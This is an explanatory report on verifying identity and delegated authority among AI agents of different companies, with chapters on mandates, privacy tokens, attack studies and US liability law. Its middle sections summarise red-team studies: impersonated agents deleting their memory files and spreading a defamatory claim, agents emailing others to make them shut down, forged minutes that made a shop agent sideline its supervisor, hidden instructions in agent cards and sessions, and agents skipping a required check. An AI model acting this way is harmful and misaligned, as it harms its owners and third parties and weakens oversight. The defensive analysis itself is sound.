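Authority does not pass from one row of this table to the next. The repairer's agent gets its authority from the repairer, and the insurer only asks it for a price. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026; not Glover's report of the same title) calls such a request "service invocation" and recommends it as the normal arrangement between companies. Delegation, in which one party acts on authority derived from another's, should usually stay inside one company or group with common rules.

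Madhira lists four risks of delegating authority between companies. It becomes harder to tell who is accountable, the companies may be subject to different data rules, and they may interpret the same permission differently. An attacker who breaks into one company may also be able to use authority that another company granted it. For example, if an insurer lets a repairer's agent approve payments, an attacker who breaks into the repairer can spend the insurer's money. The insurer can reduce this risk by letting the agent only submit estimates, because it can still reject a false one. Insurers can't avoid delegation entirely, though, because an outside adjusting firm that negotiates settlements has to act on the insurer's authority.

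### How the mandate should narrow

An insurer's mandate to its own agent works like the treasury mandates that GLEIF proposes. When that agent passes on part of its authority, each new mandate must be the same as the previous one or narrower. The last row of this example follows Madhira, and the first two are hypothetical:

| Holder | Highest settlement | Claims | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's claims department | $50,000 | All car claims | All of 2026 |
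| Claims agent | $20,000 | Collision and comprehensive | April 2026 |
| Negotiating agent | $5,000 | Collision and comprehensive | 18 April 2026 |

Software can check each column. A ceiling cannot be higher than the earlier one, a list cannot include anything the earlier one did not, and a time window must fit inside the earlier one. Leaving out a limit counts as widening the authority. For example, if the negotiating agent's mandate had no end date, the agent could keep settling claims in May, after the claims agent's authority had ended.

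In Madhira's example, the negotiating agent presents its mandate to a body shop and proposes to settle a collision claim for $3,200. The body shop's software verifies the signature, the issuer, the agent's key and the revocation status, then checks the request against every limit. It accepts $3,200 and would refuse $7,500. The body shop may apply a stricter limit of its own but cannot raise the insurer's. As with the hotel chain's sub-agents, the negotiating agent loses its mandate if the insurer revokes the claims agent's mandate.

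The body shop can also read the $5,000 ceiling, which weakens the insurer's bargaining position just as showing suppliers the $94 limit would weaken Meridian's.

### What the reinsurer can verify about the driver

The reinsurer can check that the insurer signed the request for cover, but it is much harder to check that a driver filed the claim and that every agent since then stayed within its authority.

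Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found no documented implementation of an A2A workflow between organisations. They therefore assessed an illustrative one, in which each company can verify only its direct neighbour and a revocation by one company doesn't reach the others. In such a workflow, the reinsurer would have to trust what the insurer told it about the driver.

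OAuth can already record who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. A list that reads "driver, insurer, adjuster" could be accurate even if the adjuster's agent had given itself more authority than it received.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual Internet-Draft, sets out what the last company should be able to check from the message and its own stored data:

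- Each party passed on no more authority than it had.
- No intermediary changed the person or company at the start of the chain.
- The agent presenting the authority holds the matching key.
- The information about revocations is authentic and recent enough to use.

Reece wants these checks to work without a call to the first company, because a call takes time, fails if that company's server is down, and lets that company see every use of its authority. Without the call, the last company may act on old revocation data, so it must refuse requests once that data passes a maximum age. Reece specifies no mechanism and finds no widely deployed one that does all this.

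*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a test of part of this problem, run with synthetic data on one computer. A client and the agents of a patient, a hospital and an insurer handled a medical reimbursement. Each message carried the sender's signature and separate evidence of the original authority. The software rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The full set of checks took about 5 milliseconds, not counting network delays, so skipping them would save little time.

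The attack that succeeded changed the authority that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve the reimbursement. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order but didn't compare what each was allowed to do. The test covered one component, and an outsider would have needed the key that protected the evidence to use the attack against the whole system.

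In another experiment, the hospital's agent did have that key, because all the parties that created or checked the evidence shared it. The agent changed the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000 and recomputed the evidence, and the insurer's software accepted the result. Every signature came from the right sender, but the shared key could show only that one of its holders had written the amount.

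The patient's agent could prevent this by signing the €120 limit with its own private key. The insurer could verify the signature with the public key, but neither the insurer nor the hospital could forge it. Later parties could then add tighter limits but not replace the original.

If only the adjusting firm signs the record of its appointment, a thief who steals the firm's key can also falsely claim that the insurer appointed it for any case. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares several ways to record such appointments and finds that records also signed by the appointing company resist this forgery. The insurer would have to sign each appointment, which adds little work if its own agent already makes them.

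### Five links, each correct 99% of the time

Suppose a claim depends on five links, and the companies verify each one correctly 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

About 49 in every 1,000 claims would contain at least one mistake. To get the whole chain right 99% of the time, the companies would have to verify each link correctly about 99.8% of the time.

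The checks are not independent when several links rely on the same issuer, revocation service or key. This doesn't necessarily make the chain less accurate on average. If all five checks used one registry that was wrong 1% of the time, and made no other mistakes, the whole chain would be correct 99% of the time. But all five checks would be wrong at the same time, so none could expose the others' mistakes. The registry could be wrong for three and a half days in a row, and every claim in that time would go through five bad checks.

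Theft does more damage when companies share a key. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing a key to a thief. The chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%, whether they share a key or not. But a thief who steals a separate key can sign as one company, while a thief who steals a shared key can rewrite the authority for the whole chain, as the hospital's agent did.

The 99% figure also describes ordinary mistakes better than it describes fraud. A fraudster looks for the company with the weakest checks and sends every false claim through it, so the average across companies is a poor measure of how much fraud gets through.

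### What the companies still have to agree on

The driver's claim raises all four problems that Surapani and colleagues call unsolved in building trust across several organisations: whose assertions to trust, what a task's scope means in each company's systems, whose evidence settles liability, and how much of the chain to disclose.

The insurer may receive a repairer's licence signed by a trade association it has never heard of. The signature can be valid even if the association has no power to license anyone. Madhira proposes registries that list which issuers have standing in each industry, though somebody still has to decide who goes on the list. According to Reece, software can get a stranger's key, but no software can fully establish at first contact that the key belongs to the real organisation. Once the companies have established this, the organisation can use its old key to vouch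 for its new one, so they don't need to repeat the check.

Companies that trust each other can still interpret an agent's scope differently. One company's software might use "settle" to mean agreeing on an amount, and another's might use it to mean paying. A $4,800 repair is within the $5,000 ceiling, but 8% sales tax brings the bill to $5,184, and the mandate doesn't specify whether the ceiling includes tax. Madhira wants a common core vocabulary, with additional terms for each industry, and would have software refuse any request it can't interpret. That is safe, but insurers would reject many honest claims until their vocabularies matched.

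If the insurer pays a false claim, each company will have only its own part of the record. The repairer's log might show that the adjuster approved a second estimate, while the adjuster's log shows only the first. Surapani and colleagues ask whose evidence should govern in such a case and what each party must keep. A common claim number and signed receipts for each message would settle many factual disputes. They would be weaker evidence of fault because, as Madhira notes, a signed chain doesn't establish who controlled the software or its safeguards. The log also has to identify a responsible company. In the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, the agent can never be the responsible party, partly because it may exist for only a few seconds.

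*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from those that several run under agreed rules. Claims handling between companies would belong to the second group, where no company can impose a fix for these problems on its own. The companies should therefore agree in their contracts, before the first claim, which issuers to trust, what vocabulary to use and what records to keep.

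### A prototype that withholds the patient's name

Disclosure is the hardest of the four problems, because evidence that helps the last company trust the first may also reveal who the patient is. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a prototype that leaves out the patient's identity. A clinic's agent asks an insurer's agent whether a treatment is covered, and the insurer's agent can consult a specialist network. Each organisation has its own system and files, and the agents exchange short messages in ordinary English.

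The clinic replaces the patient's number with a token:

token = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, patient number)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns the key and the patient number into a 64-character token. The same patient always gets the same token, and nobody can recover the patient number from it without the key. The key is essential because the clinic's patient numbers look like CLN-0001, so there are only 10,000 possible numbers. If the clinic used an ordinary hash without a key, anyone could quickly compute the tokens for all of them and find the match.

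The insurer's agent looks up the token in its enrolment table, which already lists it with an insurance number and a plan. It then checks the coverage rules. If coverage depends on whether the treatment is medically appropriate, it sends the specialist's agent a description of the case without the token.

In the sample run, the clinic proposed "conservative management" for a patient with moderate knee pain. The specialist's agent found this appropriate, but the insurer's agent replied that the patient's plan didn't cover it. That reply may be a scope error, because the insurer's sample rules have no entry for conservative management but cover physiotherapy, which is part of it, under all three plans. A person at the clinic would probably have asked the insurer again.

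Vaughan and Vaughan showed that the three agents could complete such an exchange without sending a name or patient number. They used invented data and made only a few manual runs. They did not measure accuracy, speed or how the agents handled failures, and no clinician reviewed the advice. They did not test security, so it is unknown whether a hidden instruction could make an agent reveal a patient's identity.

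The token also protects the patient's privacy less from the insurer than from the specialist. Before a real insurer could recognise a token, somebody would have to match it to a member, perhaps by having the clinic send it once with the member's insurance number. From then on, the insurer would know which patient the token referred to. That is reasonable, since an insurer has to know whom it covers, and the token would still hide the patient from outsiders.

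The specialist has the least information, so it can check the least. It can't tell whether ten similar requests concern ten patients or one patient ten times, which could matter in a fraud investigation. The insurer could solve this by giving the specialist a different token for each patient, computed with a key the insurer uses only for that specialist. The specialist could then spot repeats but could not match its list of tokens with another company's.

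The specialist also receives no proof that a licensed clinic described the patient. The calling system identifies itself with an access key, which has the same weakness as any other shared secret. The clinic could sign the medical description and attach proof of its licence without naming the patient. This works less well for a village clinic with one patient who has a rare disease, because the clinic's name and the diagnosis together may identify that person.

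### Revealing part of a credential

With selective disclosure, the holder of a credential can reveal only some of its contents, and the recipient can still verify the issuer's signature. In Glover's scenario, medical providers use it to share only the details relevant to the claim.

In SD-JWT, one format for this, the issuer combines each field with a random value, computes a fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints. The driver's agent could then show a repairer the policy's expiry date and its random value but keep the home address private. The repairer recomputes the date's fingerprint and finds it on the signed list. Without the random values, someone could guess a hidden field and test the guess against its fingerprint.

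Two repairers that shared their records could still recognise the driver, because both would see the same signature. BBS+, another technique that Surapani and colleagues mention, can avoid this by producing a fresh proof each time. They warn that no standard method yet exists for combining proofs from several steps into one without letting recipients piece together the hidden information.

For an ordinary claim, the reinsurer needs the date, the amount, proof that the policy was in force, and the insurer's signature, but not the driver's name or medical history. If it later suspects that the insurer inflated the claim, it will need the full file. When the insurer first asks for cover, it could send a fingerprint of that file, computed with a random value. It would hand over the file itself only if there were a dispute, and the reinsurer could then check that nobody had changed the file since.

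## What agents do when a counterparty's identity is false: tests and attacks

A signature protects a company only if the company's software checks it and stops when the check fails. Researchers have tested whether agents do this, mostly in laboratories and simulated markets. Many of the models they used are one or two years old, and newer ones may do better.

### A language model in charge of the checks

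Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a DID prototype in which the language model that chose each next step also passed every credential to the verification software. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a smaller version of each, which OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025.

| Procedure | Toolkit | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in one organisation authenticate each other, and one issues the other a credential | LangChain | 100 |
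| The same procedure in the other organisation | AutoGen | 100 |
| Agents from the two organisations authenticate each other over A2A | Both | 10 |

GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in AutoGen and between the organisations, but its completion rate was low in LangChain, even though the instructions were almost the same. One cause was the way each toolkit gave the model its tools. A company therefore can't judge how reliable such an agent will be just from knowing which model it uses.

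Some agents asked again for data they already had, and others authenticated successfully and then waited for a message that never came. In several runs the model left a field out of a credential or misspelled an attribute, so the signature no longer matched. The verification software correctly rejected these credentials, but the agents presenting them were genuine. If the hotel chain's agent made the same mistake, the distributor would turn away a real customer.

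In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough to issue a credential, even though their instructions required checks in both directions. This security failure happened once in roughly 800 runs of the procedures that issue credentials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 140. Both agents were genuine, and the researchers didn't test an impostor. An impostor would ask for the one-way check deliberately and could ask repeatedly.

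Ordinary code rejects a missing signature regardless of what the other agent says. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, it stopped every impostor whose certificate did not verify, while language models alone let nearly half through. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues now plan to move credential handling into ordinary code. The model would still decide when to start a dialogue and whether privacy rules allow it to share a credential, and it would still interpret the claims in credentials. Using code would also save time, since looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time.

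*KC-Bench* (2026) tested whether retail agents would question a mismatch between a customer's name and email address before going on. The agents overlooked completely unrelated addresses as readily as ones similar to the name, and were no more likely to notice the mismatch when the request was simple. This let a caller in the simulated shop obtain another customer's address and order history. *KC-Bench* recommends enforcing identity checks in the software that releases the data, where comparing the two fields takes a line or two of code.

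### Four failures that need different remedies

If the distributor discovers that an order for refrigerators was bad, any of four things may have gone wrong.

| Failure | Example | What an identity check can do | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name | An outsider claims to be the hotel chain's agent | Stop it, if the distributor knows the chain's key or trusts an issuer that vouches for it | A call to the chain's published number |
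| Stolen key | A thief signs the order with the chain's real key | Stop it only after someone revokes the key | Keys locked in hardware, low spending limits |
| Hidden instructions | Text on a web page makes the chain's genuine agent order 60 refrigerators | Nothing, because the agent is genuine | A mandate with a tight limit, approval by a person |
| A lie | The chain's genuine agent says it has paid when it hasn't | Show who lied | Checking the bank account before shipping |

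*AgentDID* (2026) similarly distinguishes forging an agent's identity from making a genuine agent misreport its state, such as its workload or abilities. Companies sometimes respond to a failure by buying a better identity check that could not have prevented it. If hidden instructions had misled the hotel chain's agent, a stronger signature would only have made the distributor more confident in a bad order.

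### A false name

Cryptographic checks work well against false names. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes two ways a rival trading agent might try to use a successful agent's reputation. If the rival presents the successful agent's DID, it has to forge a signature without the private key, which is practically impossible. If it presents its own DID but claims to be the successful agent, the verifier can see in the registry whose DID it is and rejects the claim.

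This is a formal argument rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the registry is sound and that the verifier already knows which DID it is looking for. A criminal also doesn't have to impersonate anyone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that one adversary can create many identities to manipulate a reputation system. If the criminal creates 50 DIDs and has them praise each other, each DID will still pass the signature check.

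Agents without an identity check have to judge by appearances. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 researchers tried to mislead six agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and almost unrestricted control of their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were new at the time but are now several releases behind.

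One researcher changed the display name on a Discord account to match the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the permanent account number had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation, and the agent accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and it let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

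The agent checked the right evidence in the first channel but not in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable number. Having code compare the number before every privileged command would be more reliable. Companies face the same risk if they check a counterparty once and then trust every later session that uses its name.

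After the two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner again and reported a made-up emergency that included a defamatory accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on a social network for agents. A false identity can therefore harm people who have no dealings with either side.

These are case studies, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. When a researcher wrapped requests in fake administrator tags, an agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and resisted more than 14 variations of the trick.

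### Claims of authority in an office shop

An impostor can also give a real name but claim authority they don't have. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of a trial in which an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Staff tried to trick it, partly for fun.

During a vote on a name for the shop's chief executive, which was another AI agent, an employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the trial had to restore the AI agent to the role.

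The AI chief executive was a weak safeguard in general. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before answering, helped more. Those procedures dealt with prices, but a company could handle claims of authority the same way, for example by accepting a vote's result only from the system that counted the votes.

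Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom. According to Particle News' *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, they used fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes to persuade Claudius to stop making a profit and to sideline its supervisor. Claudius also gave away stock and approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A rule that only a signed mandate can change the shop's policy would have blocked the policy change, however convincing the forged minutes looked.

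Neither Project Vend nor *Agents of Chaos* tested one company's agent against another's. Most of the impostors were people, who can invent a new story when the first one fails. Another company's agent could do the same, and could make a thousand attempts more easily than a person could.

*DUMA-Bench* (2026) turns such tricks into repeatable security tests for agents. In one test, a caller says a manager has authorised a change of email address. In another, a caller claims VIP status and demands an urgent refund. The benchmark also includes a genuine customer who completes the verification and asks for a refund. Without this case, an agent that refuses everyone would look perfectly secure.

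### A stolen key or account

A thief who has the real key can put a valid signature on a false message. The recipient then needs evidence that does not depend on the stolen key, and agents can be poor at recognizing this.

A researcher in the *Agents of Chaos* study emailed the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents from an unfamiliar address. The message claimed to come from their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim.

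The agents' reasoning was poor, though. They asked Andy's Discord account to confirm who was using it and received the reply, "I am still me, your creator". A thief would have given the same reply, so if the email had been true, the agents would have kept obeying the thief. They also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account.

The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph, and the agents refused that too. One replied that accepting it would let the sender define what counts as proof. That is sensible, but an owner who really had lost an account would have no way to prove their identity to the agents. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents had no trusted outsider to ask.

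The hotel chain and the distributor could agree in advance that either may suspend the agent's orders by phone, and that restoring them takes two named people. A criminal could use the phone line to stop genuine orders, but a day's delay to a delivery usually costs less than losing £38,000 of refrigerators.

### A genuine agent under someone else's control

An agent can pass every identity check and still follow an outsider's instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent running on Kimi K2.5 to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent's memory then held a link to a document that the researcher could still edit.

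The researcher then added rules in the form of holidays. On one holiday the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent them manipulative emails to try to do so. It also removed people from the server after the researcher listed them as banned. Nobody had stolen the agent's account, so its messages came from the right sender.

One agent shared a link with other agents without being asked, which gave a researcher a route to them too. Sharing helped in another case, where a Claude Opus 4.6 agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, saw that another agent had complied, and warned it that the request looked like social engineering. Both then became more cautious. Whether sharing helped or did harm depended on what the agents shared, so a company would be unwise to let its agent adopt rules from another company's agent without review.

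A connected counterparty can do something similar during an ordinary exchange. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this agent session smuggling. An A2A session can retain earlier messages, and eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* explains that once such a session is open, a malicious agent can insert hidden instructions between a normal request and its answer. The other agent may then leak data or take actions that its principal never approved.

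An identity check at the start of the session doesn't prevent this, because the malicious agent may be who it says it is, though the victim can use the result to decide whom to block afterwards. Limiting what any message can cause is better protection. If Cascade's agent hid an instruction in its offer for the tents, Meridian's software could still refuse any price above $94 and any payment to an account that Meridian had not approved.

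### A genuine agent that lies

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how buying agents respond to sellers that lie about themselves. In a simulated market, agents bought meals or building work for customers. Some sellers' descriptions contained false claims, such as a Michelin listing, invented reviews or warnings about competitors. Others contained text posing as a system instruction to choose that seller. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and measured how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest seller.

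The tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than one payment to the dishonest seller in most tests, although Gemini's average rose to 1.6 in one test with a false emergency message. Fake awards and invented popularity won more payments from two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. When given false instructions, the weaker models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to the dishonest seller. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

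The simulated market gave agents no way to verify an award, so the stronger models could only ignore the claim. A restaurant with a real Michelin listing might have gained just as little from mentioning it. A signed credential from the awarding organisation would let a buying agent tell a real claim from a false one.

In the experiments, every model also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some tests. This bias would help an impostor, because a fraudster with no stock to look up can answer faster than an honest seller. The software should therefore finish its identity checks before it lets the model accept any offer.

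In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents sent each other emails with false claims about payments and transfers of goods. The researchers could check payments against a ledger. They had no log of transfers, so they inferred those from each agent's stock and probably missed some false claims. When they audited 46 claims, 40 had been classified correctly.

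No identity check would have stopped those emails, since the agents didn't disguise who they were. A supplier that receives a signed message claiming payment should still check its bank account before shipping the goods.

### False agent cards

A deceptive agent card may copy another company's name or contain false claims under its owner's name. Unit 42 warns of cards that imitate a legitimate agent by using a similar name, similar skills or a slightly misspelled address. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes a hypothetical fake hotel agent that diverts a traveller's payment to a criminal's website.

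*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, far more than API Evangelist had counted. Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for other agents to make its cryptocurrency service their top recommendation, but it didn't impersonate anyone.

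The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so a copy of an honest company's card with only the address changed could have looked harmless to them.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also asked nine language models to screen the cards. Three of the results show how much the choice of model matters:

| Model | Suspicious or malicious cards caught, out of 28 | Harmless cards wrongly flagged, out of 282 |
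|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

A company that used Claude Haiku 4.5 would catch every bad card but turn away nearly half of the honest ones. Of 260 artificial attack cards, different models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. Screening can reveal manipulative wording, but it can't establish who published a card.

A signature made with a known key can establish that. It also helps when an attacker breaks into a genuine company's website and replaces its card. The false card is then at the right address and passes any check against a list of approved domains. If the company keeps its signing key on a different system, the attacker can't sign the replacement.

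### Weaknesses in A2A itself

Two companies can follow every rule of A2A and still be open to attack. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the text of A2A version 1.0 into a formal model, then searched that model for gaps. They confirmed 11 weaknesses that remain even when everyone turns on every optional safeguard. Three of these weaknesses directly involve identity.

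A server groups related tasks into a shared conversation, but the specification doesn't require it to check that a client owns the conversation it wants to join. One authenticated client could therefore join another client's conversation, learn from its history and plant false information there. If a competitor did this to Meridian, it might learn what Meridian had offered for the tents. The server can prevent this by tying each conversation to the client that started it.

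Identity also gets lost along a chain of agents, because each one authenticates only the agent that called it. If an agent further down the chain asks for a login, the request can look to the user as if it came from their own agent. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep the login and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues want the request to carry a signed record of who started it, and the login to work only for the agent that needs it.

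The skills on an agent card are the publisher's own claims, even when the card has a valid signature. An agent could advertise expertise in medical billing, receive patients' data and return invented results without breaking any rule of the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues propose that outside bodies sign statements about particular skills. A medical billing association could then vouch for an agent's skill, though not for how it behaves on a given day.

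They also note that a client receiving live updates may keep getting them after its access is revoked. A company that withdraws a mandate should therefore also close any open connections.

The researchers analysed the specification, not companies' products, so a careful company may already have closed these gaps in its own software. They told the A2A project about the problems with shared conversations and lost identity, and its steering committee is working with them on changes.

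### Newer models and proven labels

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in 27,826 valid runs. In each run, a lead agent divided a task among four helper agents. The lead agent saw a label for each helper, which could show the helper's model or whether the helper belonged to the lead agent's own model family. One helper had a risky goal, such as running a clean-up program that deletes too much.

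The lead agent obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what was carried out rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's examples, the models behind the labels changed along with the labels, so the false labels may not explain the whole increase.

The researchers then tried three defences with one model, Minimax-M3, in three programs for running agents. They could hide the labels, prove that the labels were genuine, or require a check before the agent changed anything. These are the scores for harm at the end of a run, where higher is worse:

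| Program | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proven | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels raised the harm score in all three programs, though only slightly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more credible without making the helper safer. Hiding the labels improved most of their other measures but lowered final harm only in OpenClaw.

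All the agents in this test worked inside one system, and the labels described models rather than companies, but a similar mistake could happen between companies. If a distributor verifies that an order came from the hotel chain, the distributor's agent may check the amount and delivery address less carefully. Software should therefore take the agent's permissions from its mandate, and a verified name should not widen them.

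### No documented loss from an impersonated company agent

None of these studies documents a real loss caused by someone impersonating a company's agent. The newsroom shop lost money, but to reporters who were testing it. The hotel agent that diverts a payment is hypothetical, and the one malicious card in the internet survey advertised its own service.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that companies are safe. A supplier that ships goods to a buyer with a false identity may record the loss as ordinary fraud, especially if its logs don't show whether a person or an agent placed the order. It may also prefer not to disclose the loss.

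Criminals have had few targets so far. The survey found about one valid card for every 116,000 domains, and most live procurement and payment systems between companies admit only pre-approved partners. Criminals can target many more companies by defrauding people over email.

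## Who bears the loss when an agent was an impostor

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 24,768 complaints about them in 2025 (IC3, 2026). Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* puts the losses at $3.046 billion, up from $2.77 billion on 21,442 complaints in 2024. The average loss fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. Of the crimes IC3 tracks, only investment fraud cost victims more in total.

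These victims trusted an email, so the figures don't predict what companies will lose through agents. But the frauds have led to lawsuits between companies that the same criminal deceived. The criminal has usually vanished by then, and the court has to decide which victim bears the loss. These cases are a useful guide to how courts might treat losses caused by someone impersonating an agent.

### How US law treats an order from an agent

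Suppose Cascade, a supplier in the MACH Alliance's tent prototype, receives an order in the name of the retailer Meridian Crossing for 100 tents at $91.68 each. Cascade's agent accepts the order without anyone at either company looking at it, and Cascade ships the tents on thirty days' credit. When the invoice for $9,168 arrives, Meridian refuses to pay because no one there wanted the tents.

The order could have come from an impostor using only Meridian's name, a thief with Meridian's stolen key, or Meridian's own agent acting beyond its mandate. Meridian's liability differs in each case.

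Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Its section 14 lets two companies' electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions. Meridian therefore can't refuse to pay merely because no employee approved the order. According to the act's official comments, the software is the company's tool, and the necessary intention comes from how the company programs and uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might rewrite their own instructions, and left courts room to respond.

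Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic order is attributable to Meridian if it was Meridian's act, and the acts of Meridian's software count as its own. Cascade can prove this with any evidence, including the result of a security procedure, which could be anything from a cryptographic signature to a phone call. A stronger procedure makes better evidence, but UETA creates no presumption that the order is Meridian's. A signature from Meridian's key is good evidence that Meridian placed the order, but Meridian can still disprove it.

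### An impostor with only the name

In the first version, a criminal's agent poses as Meridian's and places an order, and Cascade's agent doesn't ask for a credential. The order was not Meridian's act, so section 9 gives Cascade no claim against Meridian.

Cascade could instead argue apparent authority. This rule can make a company liable for someone who had no permission to act for it, if the company's own words or conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that person did. But Meridian did nothing to support the criminal's claim, so Cascade would almost certainly have to bear the loss of the tents.

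Carelessness by Meridian could change that. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that many courts consult, a company is also liable if it "carelessly caused" the belief that somebody acted for it and the other side justifiably relied on that belief. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, discussed this rule in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). The judges cited a 1945 Ohio case in which a company closed its parking lot but failed to secure it. A 17-year-old posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's car and crashed it. The Ohio court held that the company could be liable if the customer had used reasonable care.

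Meridian might make a comparable mistake by letting a retired agent's web domain lapse. If a criminal registered the domain and ordered tents using an address that Cascade had dealt with for two years, Cascade would have a much better argument that Meridian should bear the loss. It still might not win, because some later Ohio decisions require the impersonated company to have known about the impostor or to have presented the impostor as its agent.

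### A thief with the retailer's key

In the second version the signature is valid, so Meridian has to produce evidence that a thief made it. If the court accepts that evidence, the order was not Meridian's act, and the dispute is then about who was careless. The closest parallel among the email cases is a hacked account, because the thief's messages come from the genuine address.

In the *Beau Townsend* case, a Ford dealer in Ohio agreed to sell 20 Explorers to Don Hinds Ford, a dealer in Indiana, for $736,225. A hacker had been inside the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager for weeks. The hacker diverted Don Hinds's messages and let the manager see only the harmless ones. When Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, as it usually did, the hacker replied from the manager's real address and asked for a wire transfer. Don Hinds wired the money in three instalments to K.B. Key Logistics's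 account in Texas and collected the cars. The hacker emptied the account, and Beau Townsend sued for the price.

The trial court ordered Don Hinds to pay again, because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit called this view "overly simplistic" and sent the case back for a trial. It held that the loss should fall on whichever company was in the best position to prevent the fraud, and that the trial court had to decide how responsible each was. Beau Townsend had let a hacker into its email, and Don Hinds had followed payment instructions that named an unfamiliar company in another state. A third dealer received similar instructions that October, became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend.

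In each of three similar disputes that went to trial, one missed warning determined who bore the whole loss. The judges in *Beau Townsend* discussed two of them, and the third is the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025).

| Case | Sum | The missed warning | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality | $570,000 for 12 trucks | The bank details differed from all earlier ones, and the buyer didn't confirm them | The buyer, who had paid the thief |
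| Bile v. RREMC | $63,000 legal settlement | The payee's lawyer knew that somebody was after the money and didn't tell the other side | The payee, who was never paid |
| Schultz v. Smyrna | $267,658.50 in two cheques | The payer accepted a new payee in a new state without phoning | The payer |

None of these courts divided the loss, though the 2018 decision allows for it. If a court found Meridian 70% responsible for the thief's order, Meridian would pay about $6,418 and Cascade would lose the other $2,750.

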